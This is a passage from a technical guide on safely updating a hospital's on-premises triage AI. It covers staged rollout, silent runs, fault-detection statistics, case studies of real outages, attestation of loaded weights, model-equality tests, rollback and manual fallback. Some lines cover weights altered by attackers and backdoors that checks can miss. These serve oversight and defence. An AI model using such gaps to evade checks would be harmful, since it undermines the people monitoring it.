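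| All nurses | The three nurses' trial ended without a stop | The same, or a monitoring alarm |
| Other hospitals | This hospital has had 30 days of normal use | Any hospital stops for a reason that could apply elsewhere |

A partition is a section of a disk that the machine treats as a separate disk. Release 11 keeps running from one partition while the installer copies release 12 to the other, so a power cut during the copy leaves release 11 intact. The machine then restarts from the new partition and tests itself. If it doesn't report success within 20 minutes, a timer restarts it from the old one. The second copy needs another 140 GB of disk space, which costs very little compared with the AI chips.

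In the silent run, also called a shadow deployment, both versions read every patient's note but the nurse sees only release 11's answer. The engineer has to replace release 12's paging tool with one that records pages without sending them, or doctors would get two pages for every emergency.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured how many faults a silent run catches that isolated tests miss in AI components for robots. In each repetition of the experiment, the silent run caught an average of 17 cases of drift from policy and 8 of unstable retrying that isolated tests had missed. The retrying faults appeared only under live timing.

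The hospital's server may not have room for two models at once. An engineer could instead save each day's notes and run release 12 on them overnight, but this would miss faults that depend on timing. Borrowing a second server for a month is better if the vendor can supply one.

A silent run can't show how people respond. Release 12 might explain its levels so convincingly that nurses stop questioning them, which is why three nurses try it before the rest. They should work different shifts, and they shouldn't all be volunteers who like new software. For an agent that changes records or starts other processes, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests silent running or human approval of each action, so the three nurses could confirm each page before it goes out.

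The same paper recommends naming in advance the condition that stops a trial and the person with authority to stop it. At the hospital, this person should be the senior nurse on duty, who can switch back to release 11 without asking anyone. Restarting the trial should take a clinician's decision. The new version also mustn't learn or change during the trial, or it would no longer be the version that passed the tests.

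Engineers should practise rolling back to the previous version before the first stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers AI controllers trained by trial and error, likewise allows full deployment only after both rollback and monitoring have been tested. Each stage should also include one planned restart, as a smoke test does.

This plan takes about seven weeks to reach every nurse. A security patch that leaves every reply unchanged can go through the first two stages in an hour and skip the silent run. Filters can also be updated faster. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that normally keeps a live and a silent version of its filters installed side by side, so switching back is simple. Its engineers can release fixed rules quickly, but they validate learned detectors for longer because their behaviour can change unexpectedly.

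A vendor with 200 sites should choose a varied few to update first. If the update fails on an old chip that 5% of sites have, ten sites picked at random have only a 40% chance of including one with that chip. Picking a site for each type of chip guarantees that the old chip is included. The vendor should update disconnected sites late, because it may wait weeks to learn whether the update worked there.

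### How much 200 patients can reveal

If a fault affects a share p of patients, the chance that it appears at least once among n independent patients is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 1% of patients, the chance that it appears in a stage of 200 patients is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Patients in the stage | Fault affects 1% | Fault affects 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
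| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The three nurses' trial will therefore probably not reveal a fault that affects 0.1% of patients. At 100 patients a day, the fault would then affect about 36 people a year. This is why the silent run needs 3,000 patients, which it can reach in a month because it covers everyone.

Someone also has to recognise the fault. If nurses notice only half of the errors they see, the 87% falls to 63%.

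Advice written for large online services can mislead a small site. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of requests to a changed system and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. At this hospital, that would cover 5 to 20 patients, which gives at most an 18% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of patients. The hospital should run each stage for a set number of patients rather than a set number of hours.

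The mix of patients can also change during a trial. If a flu outbreak begins the day release 12 goes live, a comparison with the previous week will mix the effects of the outbreak with those of the release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers have given little formal attention to trials of new models on shifting data. Running the old and new versions over the same days avoids the simplest form of the problem.

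### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, its security program. More than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update contained detection rules, which are configuration data, and did not change Falcon's program code or AI models.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of rule with 21 input fields. The program on each computer supplied only 20 inputs. This did no harm as long as rules accepted any value in the last field, as they did in all 12 automated test cases and in several earlier releases. One of the new rules required a particular value in the 21st field, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. A checking program had passed the rule because it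 was written for 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike did not release the rules in stages. A trial on a handful of computers would probably have revealed the fault, since each one crashed the next time Windows sent a certain kind of notification. About 99% of the Windows machines were back online by 29 July. The company has since begun releasing rules to successive groups of computers, with a waiting period after each, and customers can choose when and where the rules install.

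A spare partition would have helped only if the rules were stored on it. Sites often keep filter rules and settings in a shared area so that both versions can use them, and a bad file there can crash both. The hospital should keep a copy of all these files on each partition.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Some faults do not crash the system. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's replies worse in August and September of that year, none of which came from new weights.

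| Fault | Began | Extent | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix released on 4 September and complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| A wrong setting put stray characters in replies, such as Thai in English text | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
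| A change to how Claude picks words set off a compiler fault, which could discard the most probable word | 25 or 26 August (the post gives both) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

Anthropic tries changes on small groups first. By the formula above, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 200. But requests sent to the wrong server got somewhat worse replies, which are hard to recognise. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline too, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

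On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread over the servers made the first fault worse. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. The hospital can make such connections easier to spot by keeping one dated log of every change, including changes to networks and load, and by recording the server and version with each nurse's complaint.

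A fault that affects few requests on average can also reach many people. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. The rate also varied between platforms. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults didn't occur. Good results at one site therefore don't show that the same model is running properly at another.

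### Attestation of the loaded weights

After the rollout, one of the hospital's servers may still be running release 11 because a restart failed. Someone may also have changed a setting since the tests. Neither problem would appear in the installer's log, so the engineer has to check the current release and settings on each server.

Attestation is a hardware-signed report of what a machine has loaded. It works like this:

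1. The hospital's checking computer sends the server a new random number.
2. The server's processor has measured, or hashed, the software that it loaded at start-up. That software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the report.
3. The processor signs the report, including the random number, with a key that the chip maker has certified. An attacker therefore can't reuse an old report.
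4. The checking computer compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

On the systems in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the main processor and the AI chips each produce a report, and the engineer needs both. The second step also depends on trustworthy software, because a malicious program could hash the right weights and load others. *Attestable Audit* (2026) addresses this with open-source server software, so the checker can read the code while the weights can stay secret.

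The customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the method works only on certain chips. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A disconnected site also has to bring in the chip makers' certificates and lists of withdrawn certificates.

A report made at start-up can't show changes made later. *AttestLLM* (2025) checks a random selection of a model's layers while the model runs. If an attacker has altered one of 32 layers and each round checks four, one round has an 87.5% chance of missing the change, but 20 rounds have about a 7% chance of all missing it. Even a perfect match can't show that the model behaves well, and attestation covers only the files someone chose to measure, so a changed prompt or document could go unnoticed.

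### Reference prompts and Moonshot's verifier

A customer who can't get an attestation report can send the server fixed prompts and compare the replies with those recorded on the test machine. The replies should match word for word if randomness is off, requests are sent one at a time, and the engine and chips are the same. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, ran one small model this way twice on a fixed build, and none of its answers to 889 questions was right in one run and wrong in the other.

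The prompts should include some for which the model is almost equally likely to produce either of two words, since a slight change in the weights can change which one it produces. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an earlier method built on such prompts. The paper's own method uses the same general prompts for every model and adds up the evidence over time, so an engineer can check the result at any time. Reference prompts can miss changes that affect only other requests, such as a backdoor. They can also cause false alarms when a busy server processes requests together.

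Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes a larger set of reference prompts for its open-weight model Kimi K2. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that it did so because the model performed inconsistently at different hosting companies. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a tool that sends the official prompts to a deployment and compares why each reply ended, and any tool calls, with results from Moonshot's own service. Those results come with the prompts, so a disconnected site can make the comparison too.

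An engineer ran it on the engine vLLM and reported the results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Out of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The engineer's copy produced 218, for three main reasons:

- The engine left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply.
- It converted empty messages into a different format, which then appeared as stray text in the prompt.
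- It rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected form.

After fixes to the prompt template, the number rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Most of the remaining errors were badly formed calls or calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service blocks calls to unoffered tools with an extra component that vLLM lacked. A hospital in this situation could have had the right weights, and an attestation report confirming them, but a system that hardly worked.

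Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces the successor, which has six checks covering areas such as settings, image input, very long replies and tool calls. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. The programming test isn't public. Passing all six checks doesn't show how the model handles the hospital's own prompts and tools, and a different model with similar scores could also pass.

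### Comparing two deployments statistically

If randomness has to stay on, two correct deployments will give different replies to the same prompt, so an engineer has to compare many replies from each. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected an average of ten replies to each prompt from a service and from a trusted copy. Their test measures whether replies from different sources differ more than replies from the same source do. Its median detection rate across the kinds of alteration they tried was 77.4%. When they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

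*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test rarely detected 8-bit copies of smaller models. When only a fifth of the replies came from a substitute model, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would have by chance. Differences between engines also led to false results, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone changed the weights.

A site with open weights can run a stricter check. If both deployments use the same random seed when they choose words, nearly all the randomness disappears, and *DiFR* (2025) argues that this makes it much harder for a wrong model to pass. The checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. A customer who runs open weights has all three, but a customer of vendor-operated equipment usually lacks the weights.

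### Watching the system in daily use

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other American agencies and partners in six countries. The guidance covers systems that control physical processes, such as those in power stations and water treatment. It recommends defining a known good state, or limits for safe behaviour, so that operators know when to restore a backup. It also recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from any human user's.

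One useful measure of the triage assistant is how often nurses change the level it proposes. If they normally change 8%, then with 700 patients a week, chance alone moves the figure by about one percentage point, so an alarm at 11% would seldom go off without a cause. But it would miss a problem in a small group. If pregnant patients are 5% of arrivals and nurses begin changing 20% of the levels proposed for them, the overall figure rises by only 0.6 points. The hospital should look at such groups separately, over a month or more.

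The figure also misses every error that nurses accept. A clinician should therefore rate 50 random notes each week without seeing the assistant's answers. The engineer can run the reference prompts every night and count slow replies, cut-off replies and unexpected characters. After its faults, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, and a site can do the same on a smaller scale.

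### Returning to the older version

NSA advises keeping an encrypted copy and a hash of every release in a tamper-proof place, so an organisation can quickly return to the last known good state. But the stored release number that blocks rollback attacks also stops the hospital's own engineer from reinstalling release 11.

The machine can store two numbers instead. One is the highest release it has received, which lets it reject older disks. The other is the lowest release it may start. The hospital leaves the second number at 11 during the rollout, so it can switch partitions freely, and raises it to 12 after 30 days of normal use. If release 12 closes a flaw that attackers are using, the hospital should raise the number as soon as release 12 works. The machine should keep both numbers in a chip that restoring an old disk can't reset.

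After that, going back takes a signed permission, which is a small file with these fields:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The hospital's triage server 2 | Use at another site |
| Change allowed | From release 12 to release 11 | A return to something older still |
| Expiry date | 31 August 2027 | Use years later, when release 11 has more known flaws |
| One-time number | 48213 | A second use of the same file |
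| Signatures | The vendor's and the hospital's | A decision by one person or one stolen key |

The vendor should sign the permission to return to release 11 only if that release has no serious flaw that the site is exposed to. A disconnected site can't wait for a disk during an emergency, so the vendor can send the permission along with the update. A thief couldn't use the permission without the hospital's signature. The installer checks every field in the permission, lowers the minimum release to 11 and marks the one-time number as used.

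Restoring the old weights doesn't undo what release 12 wrote while it was running. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* stresses that the versions of an application's code, data pipelines and models must stay consistent.

| What release 12 left behind | What can go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Database records | Release 11 can't read a new field or format | Avoid changes that release 11 can't read until the rollout is over |
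| Embeddings, the numbers used to search documents | Release 11 may use a different embedding model, so searches return the wrong passages | Keep the old index and add new documents to both |
| Agent memory, the notes that an AI keeps for later tasks | Release 11 acts on release 12's mistakes | Label every note with its version, then set aside those from release 12 until someone has reviewed them |
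| Urgency levels and pages | Patients may still be waiting at the wrong level | Have a clinician reassess everyone in the department |

Memory can cause errors even when its contents are true. In the vLLM case, Kimi K2 sometimes copied the format of tool-call labels that another system had left in the conversation, and the engine then rejected the model's calls. Restoring a complete backup from before the update would remove such leftover text, but it would also delete real patients' records from the weeks since. The hospital should therefore restore only the model and its index, and repair the records one by one.

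### Working without the AI

Sometimes neither the new release nor the previous one is fit to use, for instance when release 12 misses emergencies and release 11 has a flaw that attackers are exploiting. CISA recommends that every process that uses AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators set the limits for reverting in advance. The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for those limits.

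A factory can keep a furnace's old controller connected and let it take over if the AI's output leaves its permitted range or stops arriving. The switchover should be automatic, because a problem in a system that directly controls equipment can escalate before anyone notices. CISA says language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in such settings. Some equipment now arrives with AI features built in, so contracts should let the operator turn them off.

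Staff need to remember how to do the work without the AI. CISA warns that people who rely on AI can lose their manual skills, and suggests training them to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. That warning is about operational technology, but the same risk applies to hospital triage. Nurses could practise by working one shift a month without the assistant. If rating each patient by hand takes two extra minutes, a full day without the assistant needs about three and a half more hours of nursing time, and the hospital should know how it would cover them.

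### The record of one completed update

An auditor who arrives a year later should be able to reconstruct the update without asking anyone who took part. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* lists the hashes of both versions, the trial's dates and size, the measurements, any alarms, the reason for any rollback and what staff did to repair the effects. An on-premises site needs to add the origin checks and the tests. For release 12, the record might look like this:

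| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Release 12 replaces release 11; full configuration and hashes of both attached |
| Origin | Manifest signed with the vendor's key K2; hospital's signature added on 26 February 2027 |
| Changes | New weights and one new prompt instruction; driver unchanged; full re-evaluation required |
| Tests | Limits fixed on 11 January, before the update arrived; all slices passed; 41 negative flips, each read by a clinician |
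| Exceptions | None |
| Copy and self-test | 1 March; all hashes correct; 300 of 300 reference replies matched |
| Silent run | 2 to 31 March; 3,012 patients; no missed emergencies |
| Three nurses | 1 to 21 April; 204 patients; stopped for one day on 9 April because of slow replies |
| Cause of the stop | A nightly backup had overrun; engineers moved it and a clinician approved the restart |
| All nurses | From 22 April; no alarms in 30 days |
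| Running version | Attestation reports from all servers on 22 April, with the random numbers used |
| Way back | Practised on 24 February in 11 minutes; minimum release raised to 12 on 22 May; permission held until 31 August |
| Manual working | Last practised on 14 February |
| People | Names of those who approved the update, could stop it and investigated the alarm |

The auditor shouldn't rely on the table alone. Hashing the weights on one server and comparing the result with the manifest takes about five minutes. The auditor can use the hash that the hospital sent to the vendor in January to confirm that nobody changed the limits after seeing the results. The auditor can also check the stop on 9 April against the server's log. If the log shows slow replies on other days when nobody stopped the trial, the hospital didn't follow its own rule.
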